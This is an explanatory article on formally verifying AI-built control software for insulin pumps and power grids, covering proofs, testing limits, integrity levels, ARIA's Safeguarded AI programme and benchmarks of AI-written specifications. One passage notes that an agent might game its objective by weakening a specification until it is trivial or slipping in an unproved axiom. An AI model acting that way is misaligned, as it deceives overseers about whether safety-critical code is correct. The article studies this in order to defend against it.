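# Formal verification of AI-built control software for power grids and closed-loop medical treatment

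## What formal verification proves, and what it would have to cover here

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking each step, to show that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. A specification states precisely, in logic, what the system must do or must never do. Researchers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a good deal of cryptographic software this way, though for most of the field's history the cost kept industry away. The kernel, seL4, is the standard example. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), its 2009 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, for a program of 8,700 lines.

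Language models have reduced the work of writing proofs. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a compiler researcher describes how an AI agent took four days to produce a 7,800-line proof comparable to one that had taken months by hand. Models also write programs, which can include the software that balances a power grid or doses a patient automatically. An error in such software can hurt people before anyone notices it, which makes a proof attractive. The proof's guarantee would depend on the specification, the code, the physical process under control and any part of the controller that learned its behaviour from data, and strength in one of these does not make up for a gap in another.

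### Two control loops

Both applications are closed loops, in which a controller measures a physical process, acts on it and measures again without waiting for a person. Engineers call the physical process the plant, whether it is a transmission network or a human body.

In automatic insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes from the fluid between cells, so its readings lag behind blood glucose. An algorithm calculates the next dose from recent readings and past doses, and a pump delivers it. The body absorbs the insulin over hours, while meals, exercise and illness raise or lower glucose. The algorithm cannot take back a dose. Too much insulin can leave a person unconscious or dead, and too little usually causes harm more slowly.

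On a grid, instruments measure voltages, power flows and frequency. Dispatch software sets how much each generator should produce and whether each battery should charge or discharge. The machines respond at different speeds, and the paths power takes through the network depend on physical laws. Supply has to match demand continuously. If an overloaded line disconnects, its load shifts onto neighbouring lines, which may then disconnect too. A large grid is unique and serves millions of customers, whereas a pump treats one patient and may have a million identical copies in use.

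### What a proof consists of

A typical safety result has the form "this system, under these assumptions, never does that". A small invented example shows what each phrase means.

Suppose an insulin pump gives a dose every five minutes, and a safety function must keep the total delivered in any hour at or below L units. The specification is that any twelve consecutive doses add up to at most L. The implementation is code that receives a nonnegative requested dose r, adds up the previous eleven doses to get A, and delivers u = min(r, L − A), the smaller of the request and the remaining allowance.

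Testing can try many sequences of requests, but a proof can cover all of them by using an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. Here the invariant is that no dose is negative and the last twelve add up to at most L. At the start the pump has delivered nothing, so the condition holds. Suppose it holds after some step. Dropping the oldest of the twelve doses cannot raise the total, so A is at most L, the remaining allowance is not negative, and neither is the new dose u. The new total, A + u, is at most L. The condition therefore holds after every step for every sequence of requests, including those from a dosing algorithm that has gone badly wrong.

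That argument concerns a model, meaning a mathematical description of the code and whatever it interacts with. In the model, the pump delivers exactly what the code commands, arithmetic is exact, and the patient received no insulin in the hour before the start. If the patient changes the battery and the software restarts with an empty dose history, the proof remains valid, but the patient can receive twice the cap within an hour. The specification also omits glucose, so a dose well under L may still be dangerous for someone who has skipped lunch. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, an archived page from the group behind seL4, warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". A faithful specification is one that matches what its writers and the people affected meant, and the proof cannot ensure that match.

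Proofs about real software run to thousands of lines, too many for people to check by eye. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small core program, the checker, accepts or rejects each step. Kleppmann argues for letting language models write proofs because the checker will reject any nonsense they produce. But the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for a family of cryptographic systems, counts the theorem statements as part of what users must trust.

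Everything that must be right for a proof to hold in practice is called the trusted base. The seL4 project publishes its own in *What the Proofs Assume*, which lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works as the model predicts, and the absence of any device that overwrites the kernel's memory. *What the Proofs Assume* also lists the consistency of the logic and the soundness of the checker, but advises anyone worried about the proof to focus on the code and hardware assumptions.

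Experience supports that advice. seL4's developers report no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use, and small defects in every class of unverified code around it. This is the project's own account of one kernel, but an outside test of a different program gave a similar result. The experiment in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* ran 105 million malformed and random inputs through a compression library that AI agents had built and proved in Lean. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code under every Lean program, and an unverified file parser crashed. Specifications can also contain errors. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), part of a public dispute with Cryspen, reports two in the mathematical specification of Cryspen's verified cryptographic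 library. Cryspen had written that no bugs had turned up in the verified code.

Several methods produce such proofs. Model checking explores every state that a model of the system can reach. Abstract interpretation deliberately overestimates the set of values a program's variables can take, which lets it rule out whole classes of error but causes some false alarms. In deductive proof, programmers attach conditions to the code, and an automatic solver tries to prove the logical formulas that follow from them. Proof assistants are used for proofs too intricate to automate fully.

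### Why testing runs out

For large airplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sets the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure condition on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. Pumps and grids need not use the same number, but it would not be excessive for them. A million pumps running day and night accumulate almost nine billion hours a year, so at one dangerous failure per billion hours they would produce about nine such failures a year.

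Suppose failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for T hours without a failure is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives T = ln 20 / λ, which is about three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on a single system.

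*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the same figure from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, along with 4.6 billion hours for 99% confidence. A Bayesian calculation gives a similar result. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that when a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior belief can give only even odds that it will run as long again. That observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to conclude that the program's median life is a billion hours.

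*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines the obvious shortcuts for showing that software is reliable enough. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend reached the reliability target only after 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken 340,000 years of testing. The second is to run several separately written versions and vote on their outputs, which works if the versions fail independently. But Knight and Leveson had run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent failures would.

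A better objection is that a controller that acts rarely can be tested much faster than real time. Suppose the target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission and each test takes a tenth of a second. Under Butler and Finelli's formula, a system making ten decisions a second then needs 1.14 million years of testing. A system deciding every five minutes, like the pump above, needs about 380 years on one processor, or five weeks on 4,000. But the formula treats decisions as independent trials, and insulin doses aren't independent because each acts for hours. More importantly, those tests would run on simulated patients. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but answer that the doubt then moves to the test apparatus, which for a pump means whether the simulated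 bodies behave like real ones. A proof about the pump and the patient together would have to assume much the same about its model of the patient.

Counting hours of real use would avoid the need for a simulation. A million pumps would reach three billion hours in about four months, but patients would be the test subjects, and grid control software does not run on nearly as many systems. Daniels and Tudor add that any change to the software restarts the count unless its makers can justify carrying the old hours over. They also doubt that one hour of operation is equivalent to another. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. They conclude that many statistical models of software reliability give results that do not deserve confidence. Littlewood and Strigini still use probabilities,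 arguing that nobody can predict when an input that causes a fatal failure will arrive. On either view, a failure-free test of practical length is far too weak to support the claim.

Testing is still good at finding errors, but as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out, a counterexample shows only that failure is possible, not how often it happens. Proof provides a different kind of evidence, which Littlewood and Strigini describe as support for a "probability of perfection", the chance that a program contains no relevant fault. Statisticians can combine that probability with a record of operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews methods for doing this, some of them tied to staged release, in which a small early deployment limits the harm while evidence builds up. How large the probability of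 perfection should be for a given proof is a matter of judgement. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

### What "AI-built" can mean

The phrase covers at least three arrangements, and each puts its strain on a different part of the guarantee.

In the simplest case, a language model writes ordinary code. The model plays no part once the code is finished, so the program that runs on the pump or in the control room can be checked with any of the methods above. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. The agents also wrote the specifications, which a human then reviewed. The difficulty lies in the specifications, since an agent that writes both code and tests can build the same wrong assumption into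 each. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) also lists ways an agent might game its objective, such as weakening a specification until it is trivial or slipping in an unproved axiom. Its remedy is to admit a specification to the trusted base only after human review and then block agents from changing it. This prevents tampering but doesn't fix a specification that was already wrong when it was admitted. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a scheme that avoids writing a new specification by using an existing test program as one, but the proof then covers only the calls that program makes.

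An AI model may instead design the control method, such as a new formula for insulin doses or a new rule for sharing work among batteries. The code can then implement the method perfectly while the method makes glucose or grid frequency swing more and more widely. Verification therefore depends on the mathematical model of the body or network being controlled, and on the argument that connects the software's steps to that system's continuous behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that people trust a new design partly because it resembles old ones that worked, but that there is no convincing way to measure resemblance for software. A control method unlike any that humans have designed has little such history to support it, so more depends on the verification.

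In the remaining arrangement, a neural network controls the system as it runs, using sensor readings to set the dose or the dispatch. The program that evaluates the network is mostly multiplication and addition, and is comparatively easy to verify. But the network's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers produced by training, and nobody wrote down what each was for. This learned component is harder to verify, and the first difficulty is defining what "correct" would mean for every reading it might receive.

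The dose cap helps somewhat here because its proof assumes only that the requests are not negative. A neural network could therefore make the requests, and retraining it would not invalidate the proof. But if the network requested the wrong dose every five minutes, the patient would receive it whenever it fit under L, even though the cap held.

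## Which domains need verified software

The dose cap is worth proving because an overdose can kill and nobody can remove insulin once it is delivered. The same reasoning suggests five tests for whether software deserves a proof. Severity is the worst harm a fault could cause. Speed is how fast the harm arrives compared with how fast a person could notice and intervene. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the action. Exposure is the number of people who depend on the same software, which matters because a design fault, unlike a worn part, is present in every copy from the first day. The last test is whether the system has a safe stopped state, in which it can remain without hurting anyone.

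| Domain | Worst harm | Time for a person to step in | Reversible? | Exposed to one shared fault | Safe stopped state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | Hundreds of deaths | Often seconds or less | No | Every aircraft of the type | None in the air |
| Rail signalling | Hundreds of deaths | Less than a fast train needs to brake | No | Every line with the same equipment | Yes: all signals red |
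| Nuclear protection | Radioactive release across a region | Seconds | No | Every plant with the same design | Partly: a shut-down reactor still needs cooling |
| Grid operation | Blackout for tens of millions | Milliseconds (relays) to half an hour (dispatch) | In hours or days | Everyone on the network | None for the whole grid |
| Implanted and infusing devices | Death of the patient | Seconds (heart) to hours (insulin) | No | Every patient with the model | A pump can stop for a few hours; some pacemakers cannot stop at all |
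| Cloud services | Mostly lost money and data | Seconds to hours | Mostly, though not for leaked data | Millions of customers | Usually: stop, then restore |

The final column has the most influence on what a proof must cover. A railway signalling system that loses track of a train can turn every signal red, which only delays passengers, so the essential proof is that it never shows green when it shouldn't. Aircraft and power grids have no equivalent safe fallback. Cutting off a grid's supply is itself the harm, and after the Iberian blackout of April 2025 engineers worked into the next morning to restore power in Spain. Software in such systems has to keep operating sensibly when something goes wrong, which is harder to specify than stopping.

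Cloud services rank low on physical harm and very high on exposure. Their rating changes whenever a hospital or grid operator starts to depend on them, even if their code stays the same.

### Two failures

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six people, at least three of whom died of their injuries. It could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam, or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to make X-rays. The strong beam was safe only with the target in place. Earlier models had hardware interlocks to enforce this, but the Therac-25 relied on software.

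In Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software did not detect the edit, so it kept the beam settings for X-rays, but it moved the turntable to the electron position, with no target in the beam's path. The patient should have received 180 rads but received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000. The overdose in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program added one to a one-byte counter on every pass through a setup routine and checked the machine's position only if the counter was not zero. A byte holds 256 values, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

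Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found that AECL's 1983 safety analysis gave a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ that the computer would select the wrong mode, with no justification for the number. They also found that the Tyler fault had existed in the earlier Therac-20, where the hardware interlocks blew a fuse and nobody was hurt.

At 2.14 pm on 14 August 2003, the alarm program in the Ohio control room of FirstEnergy, a utility, stopped working. Two processes had written to the same data at the same moment, an error known as a race condition, and the program went into an endless loop. Unprocessed events piled up until the server failed. The backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later.

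The operators' screens did not show that the alarms had stopped, so the operators assumed all was well while three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, one after another, from 3.05 pm. Just after 4 pm the overload spread beyond Ohio, and within minutes about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no power. Anderson and Bell later estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. General Electric, which supplied the software, said that it had run for more than three million hours without triggering the fault, and that the window in which the two processes could collide lasted milliseconds.

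These cases differ on almost every test. The Therac-25 delivered its overdose too quickly for anyone to intervene, but it had a perfect safe state, with the beam off. FirstEnergy's operators had nearly two hours to act. Their alarm program could not open a circuit breaker, so an engineer looking for dangerous software could easily have overlooked it.

### From hazard to integrity level

Safety standards turn judgements like these into grades, usually called integrity levels, which set how much evidence developers must produce. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, grades by severity, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. IEC 61508 grades by how much a function has to reduce risk. Its top grade, SIL 4, allows a continuously operating function between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, and each step down to SIL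 1 allows ten times as many. For functions needed less than once a year, it instead limits the chance of failure each time the function is needed. That limit is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4, rising to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ at SIL 1. The standard recommends formal proof at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4.

Medical device makers use IEC 62304, which sorts software into three classes. Software whose failure could cause death or serious injury belongs in the highest, class C, unless something outside the software makes the risk acceptable. The software that commands an insulin pump's dose stays in class C because a mechanical stop could prevent the largest overdoses, but not a two-unit dose that is wrong for the patient at that moment.

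Under IEC 61508, the safety integrity level (SIL) an insulin pump needs can depend on how often a dangerous overdose is fatal. Suppose a maker with a million pumps in constant use will accept at most one death a year from wrong dose commands, or one in about 8.8 billion hours of use. If one dangerous overdose in a hundred is fatal, because an alarm usually wakes the wearer in time to eat some sugar, the pump may issue dangerous commands at a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which falls in SIL 3. If the alarm works less well and one in ten is fatal, the limit drops to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, which falls in SIL 4.

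The method also works for a control-room display that shows operators which lines are overloaded, although utilities do not normally give such displays a SIL. Suppose an overload that only an operator can stop from spreading occurs once in five years, and the owner will accept one large blackout in 200 years caused by a failure of the display. The display may then fail on one such occasion in 40, a probability of 0.025, which is only SIL 1.

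That modest grade assumes that operators will notice when the display fails. They will notice a blank screen and telephone for the information, but they can mistake a frozen screen for a working one and not discover the fault until they need current data, as happened in Ohio. The software that checks whether the data on the screen is current therefore deserves a higher grade, and it is small enough to prove correct.

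### How ARIA chose its domains

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British state funder of ambitious research, had to choose domains for Safeguarded AI, its £59 million programme to combine AI with mathematical guarantees. The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a system that would use a formal model of its domain and a safety specification to check what other AI agents proposed to do.

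The programme's first call for applications, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), set seven criteria, and only one, a need for high trust, resembles the safety tests above. Most of the others concerned whether a demonstration could succeed within four years. ARIA wanted problems that came in progressively larger sizes, rested on settled science and were not too sensitive to starting conditions. It also wanted a plan for handling biased data, billions of pounds of potential value and an existing method to outperform. Power dispatch fits these criteria well, since the physics is known and the difficulty comes from the number of interacting components. A patient's response to insulin fits less well, though ARIA said it was exploring medical device control. The call left out verified software because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable.

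ARIA offered £5.4 million for a first phase of pilot projects and planned a second phase of just over £8 million, in which two to four teams would build deployable products. Nine teams won places in the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). They had to find out what users needed, gather data and write test problems, so nobody expected a verified controller from them.

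One energy project, run from February 2025 to May 2026, dealt with electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* explains that Britain will soon have millions of these devices, too many for traditional dispatch by a central computer. Reinforcement learning, in which programs improve by trial and error, could coordinate them, but its lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting it. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two key outputs. One is a learning method for coordinating large populations of devices within the network's limits. The other is a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady grid frequency by capping their processors' power use. Both are advances in control, and neither summary mentions a proof. A method that accounts for network limits during training may still break them in a situation it has not encountered.

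Less public information is available about the health projects. Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, announced a project with Oxford computer scientists on AI that would recommend trial designs with verifiable guarantees, but the announcement described aims rather than results. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists a project with the drug company AstraZeneca as active until November 2027, although ARIA's call gave an end date of March 2026. More is known about a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the project team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models.

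By then ARIA had changed course. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain most of the abilities it needed anyway. ARIA moved the money to verification tools. It later dropped the second phase for physical systems and made cybersecurity the first application.

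ARIA's reasons mostly concerned how powerful AI would be deployed, rather than grids or patients. The physical demonstrations were supposed to show a safer way to deploy it than a general chat service, on the theory that developers might keep the riskiest models off the open market. ARIA concluded that events had disproved this theory. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, adds in the May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. Dalrymple also pointed out that information technology produces results faster. His leading example was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once ran over dedicated wires and now cross the internet. The grid would still benefit, but the proof would cover its network connections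 rather than its dispatch.

ARIA has since given eight cybersecurity projects £22 million. The thesis still names grid balancing and clinical trial design as areas where guarantees could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. It describes two possible systems, a planning tool whose recommendations come with checkable guarantees and an automatic controller with a runtime monitor and a backup. Ammann says both depend on the tools maturing, and leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, when the programme ends.

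### Verifying widely, or guarding a small core

As proofs become easier to produce, the case for verifying far more than the obviously dangerous parts gets stronger. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which general-purpose language models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in one language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. It also argues that attackers need only one workable chain of flaws, while defenders have to secure every entry point. The Ohio alarm program also supports verifying more widely. Engineers can misjudge which functions are dangerous, and grading reserves the best evidence for the ones they expect to be.

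The opposing case is that somebody has to write each specification for a real system and judge whether it is right, whereas the benchmark's models were given theirs. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter by Ammann promoting the call, concedes that this "remains genuinely hard". If proofs take a tenth of the effort and engineers verify ten times as much, doctors and grid engineers will have ten times as many statements to review. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* argues that "probably safe" is not good enough for AI on a grid, but meeting that standard doesn't require certainty about every line of code. On the Therac-25, enforcing one condition, that the strong beam never fires without its target, would have prevented the overdoses in Tyler and Yakima whatever else was wrong with the program.

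The two positions conflict less when general properties are separated from those specific to a domain. Some errors are wrong in any program, such as two processes corrupting shared data or a counter overflowing. Tools can look for these without a description of what an alarm or a radiation beam is for, so they need little extra specification. If proofs are also easy to produce, it is reasonable to rule out such errors almost everywhere. Doing so would have caught the Ohio race condition and the Yakima counter overflow, though nobody had foreseen either accident. Properties that depend on medicine or power engineering need experts, who are scarce, and verifying only a small core makes better use of their time.

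The core can be smaller if the system is safe when stopped. A radiotherapy machine is, so its core can be little more than an interlock. An insulin pump's core also has to keep some insulin flowing, and a grid's core has to keep balancing supply and demand. In every case, the core's proof no longer applies if an unverified program can overwrite the core's memory or use up its processor time, so the operating system kernel that keeps them apart belongs in the core too.

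## Writing down what "safe" means

Properties that depend on medicine or power engineering start as concerns about harm, but a proof assistant can use them only as formulas. Engineers convert them in four steps, each of which can leave something out: they look for hazards, state a requirement in words, define the words in terms of quantities that instruments can measure, and translate the result into logic.

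### From a hazard to a formula

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a pump delivering insulin while glucose is already low. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, later developed STPA, a method for finding how a controller could cause a hazard. Analysts take each command the controller can give and ask whether harm could follow if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, stops it too soon, or continues it too long.

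For an insulin pump, the answers might lead to a requirement that glucose never become dangerously low and never stay low for long. Doctors commonly define "low" as below 3.9 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and "dangerously low" as below 3.0. "For long" has no standard meaning, so suppose the writers choose 30 minutes. They must also decide whether "glucose" means the level in the blood, which is what harms the patient, or the sensor's delayed reading, which is all the pump can observe.

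Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. The common ones, as *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) sets out, include "always" (written □), "eventually" (◇) and "until". The formula □p means that p holds now and at every later moment, and ◇p means that p holds at some moment, now or later. Without a deadline, "eventually" is a weak requirement, since a pump that must eventually stop could run for another week. Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds time limits and applies to continuously varying signals, according to *SCP-NL2TL* (2026). With G for blood glucose, the requirement over one day becomes:

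□[0, 24 h] (G ≥ 3.0) ∧ □[0, 24 h] (G < 3.9 → ◇[0, 30 min] G ≥ 3.9)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". No ordinary insulin pump can guarantee this unconditionally, because it can withhold insulin but cannot add sugar. A usable specification must therefore also list assumptions, such as that the patient reports meals accurately and injects no extra insulin.

Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), with normal limits of 49.5 and 50.5. When a large generator fails, the frequency f drops, and at 48.8 Hz relays begin to disconnect customers. A first attempt at a requirement might be:

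□(f > 48.8) ∧ □(f < 49.5 → ◇[0, 60 s] f ≥ 49.5)

A frequency that sits at 48.9 Hz and touches 49.5 Hz for an instant every minute still satisfies this formula. Changing the last part to ◇[0, 60 s] □[0, 10 min] (f ≥ 49.5) requires the recovery to last ten minutes, but the formula is then too strict. If another generator fails four minutes after the first and the frequency dips below 49.5 Hz again, the formula is false however well the controller responded. The engineers have to decide how many failures the controller must handle, how large they can be, and how close together.

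### How close a signal came to failing

An STL formula can also be used to calculate how far a signal is from violating the requirement, a number usually called robustness. For "G ≥ 3.0", the robustness is G − 3.0. "Always" takes the smallest robustness in its time interval, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. "If p then q" takes the larger of q's robustness and the negative of p's robustness. The signal satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

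Suppose a glucose sensor reads 5.0, 4.2, 3.6, 3.4, 3.7, 4.1 and 4.6 at ten-minute intervals. The lowest reading is 3.4, so the margin for staying above 3.0 is 0.4. The recovery clause applies to each reading with a full half-hour of data after it, and its margin is the highest value in that half-hour minus 3.9. The smallest such margin is 0.2, for the half-hour that starts at 3.6 and peaks at 4.1. Because 0.2 is less than 0.4, it is also the margin for the whole requirement. If the sensor had been reading 0.3 too high, the patient's real glucose would have failed the requirement.

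Margins also make failures easier to find. A search program can adjust simulated meals or generator faults to lower the margin until it turns negative, which is often quicker than trying meals or faults at random.

### A limit on the pump and a limit on the blood

A safety property for a hospital infusion pump, which drips a drug into a vein, can limit either the rate the software commands or the drug's concentration in the blood. The code property, □(u ≤ U), requires that the commanded rate u never exceed a cap U. The body property, □(c ≤ X), requires that the concentration c never exceed a ceiling X. The choice matters because doctors care about the body property, but engineers can prove the code property from the program alone.

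The code property does not imply the body property. In the simplest model, the body is a well-mixed tank of volume V that clears the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration:

V · dc/dt = u − K · c

Here K is the patient's clearance, the volume of blood cleaned of the drug each hour. At a constant rate U, the concentration climbs towards U/K. Suppose the volume is 20 litres, the ceiling is 6 mg per litre and the pump runs at its cap of 20 mg an hour. In a patient who clears 4 litres an hour, the concentration levels off at 5 mg per litre, which is safe. In a patient with failing kidneys who clears only 2 litres an hour, it climbs towards 10 mg per litre and passes the ceiling after about nine hours, even though the pump never exceeds its cap. An injection from a nurse or a second pump running the same drug could also push the concentration past the ceiling.

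Lowering the cap to 12 mg an hour would protect the patient with failing kidneys, but it would hold the other patient's concentration to 3 mg per litre, and the drug might not work below 4. A proof of the body property therefore needs a model of the patient, including the slowest clearance the pump has to allow for. The body property doesn't imply the code property either. Running the pump at 60 mg an hour for 15 minutes breaks the cap but raises the concentration by at most 0.75 mg per litre.

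### MCAS: correct software, unsafe requirement

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too steep. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people aboard, according to Reuters.

Dewi Daniels, who co-wrote the critique of reliability statistics described earlier, sees no evidence that the software failed to meet its requirements (*Correctness by Construction*, system safety mailing list, 2020). The requirements themselves specified unsafe behaviour, apparently because the engineers had considered only a single activation.

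Simplified, the requirement was that when the measured angle exceeded a threshold, MCAS would trim the nose down by a limited amount. Trimming normally reduces the angle, so the function stops. If the sensor sticks at a high reading, the measured angle stays high after trimming, and MCAS can activate repeatedly until the stabiliser reaches its limit. One contributor to *Correctness by Construction* understood that the only check of the requirement had been to apply 2.5 degrees of trim in a simulator and confirm that a pilot could counteract it. Limiting each activation does not limit the total trim, just as capping each insulin dose does not cap the daily total. A formula that addressed the hazard more directly would have limited the total trim to what pilots could overcome, even with a failed sensor.

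The FAA's review (2022) lists safety issues including the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor and resets that produced repeated commands. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Indonesian accident report, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, found that this assumption was wrong and that, together with the repeated activations, it was inconsistent with the hazard's official grade of "Major". Aviation has two more serious grades. A mistake in hazard analysis can therefore produce the wrong formula and reduce the evidence required.

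Daniels goes further, saying that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software implemented its requirements incorrectly, while several fatal accidents followed from requirements that were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. This is one specialist's count, in an industry that checks its code unusually carefully. The Ohio alarm failure and the Yakima overdose did come from coding errors. But as proofs remove such errors, mistakes in requirements will make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

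### How faithfully AI systems write specifications

Language models can now do much of the translation from words to logic. The usual tools reject malformed formulas, but they don't detect when a well-formed formula means something different from the original words.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI translations of mathematics into Lean compile and how often they are faithful, using 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models from different companies each graded it at least nine out of ten. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean's error messages, got 87.2% of the statements to compile, but only 57.7% of the statements had faithful translations. (Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, quote 89.5% and 60.5% for the same study.) Human reviewers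 checked all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

When the agent had no other tools, adding compiler error messages raised the number of faithful translations from 45 to 127, but it also raised the number that compiled and were rejected from 9 to 76. Long repair sessions produced faithful translations less often than short ones. Across the setups with error messages, 82.9% of translations counted as faithful when the agent needed one or two steps, compared with 11.5% when it needed 19 to 24.

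Newer models have closed most of the gap for textbook mathematics. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements to compile, and the GPT-5.2 judge accepted 83.3% from each. Two AI models, one of them Opus 5.5 itself, reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, and the models may have been trained on the textbooks.

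Software requirements usually leave some things unsaid. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to specify the valid inputs and correct outputs for 581 programming-contest problems. The agents wrote for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% right, two other leading models 51.1% and 57.8%, and the best open model 25.5%. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote working code for 153 of 187 problems that it had specified incorrectly. Current models would probably score higher on specification, but the gap between specifying and programming may persist.

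Mistakes in a specification can be hard to spot. One function was supposed to return a shortest list from a collection, but its AI-written specification required only that the result be as short as the shortest list. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the answer [9] would satisfy the specification even though it isn't in the collection. The example comes from *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 13,716 AI-written programs with specifications and proofs. Of those that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks on the specification's meaning without a warning. Some warnings were false alarms caused by the reference specifications. The researchers picked out 61 suspicious-looking references and judged 36 of them probably defective.

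A proof may also need a model of an existing system, and that model must match what the system does. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the source code of eleven systems, from simple locks to distributed databases, and asked them to model each one in TLA+, a specification language for programs that run in parallel. Their benchmark, *SysMoBench*, checks, among other things, whether the model allows steps recorded from the real program. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes a later run with newer language models, which scored close to 100% for syntax but averaged about 46% for conformance to the code and 41% for required properties.

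Many of the models resembled a textbook description more than the actual code. In ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, a new vote from a server replaces its old one. Claude Sonnet's version kept both, so its vote counts could reach values that the real program never produces. In the 2025 results, the AI-written models violated 8.3% of "this never happens" properties and 41.9% of "this eventually happens" properties. An insulin pump that has to keep some insulin flowing needs both kinds.

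The benchmark's developers have since built an agent, Specula, that gets full marks for conformance and required properties on their own tasks. *Specula* (2026) reports that the agent found 249 bugs, all of which the researchers reproduced in real code. Comparing a model with a system's recorded behaviour tests whether the model describes the system correctly, which a compiler cannot do, but the test covers only behaviour that someone has recorded. Grid operators have years of measurements, but few from the emergencies that matter most.

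### Vacuous specifications

In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Every program therefore satisfies a specification whose condition can never occur, and logicians call such a specification vacuous.

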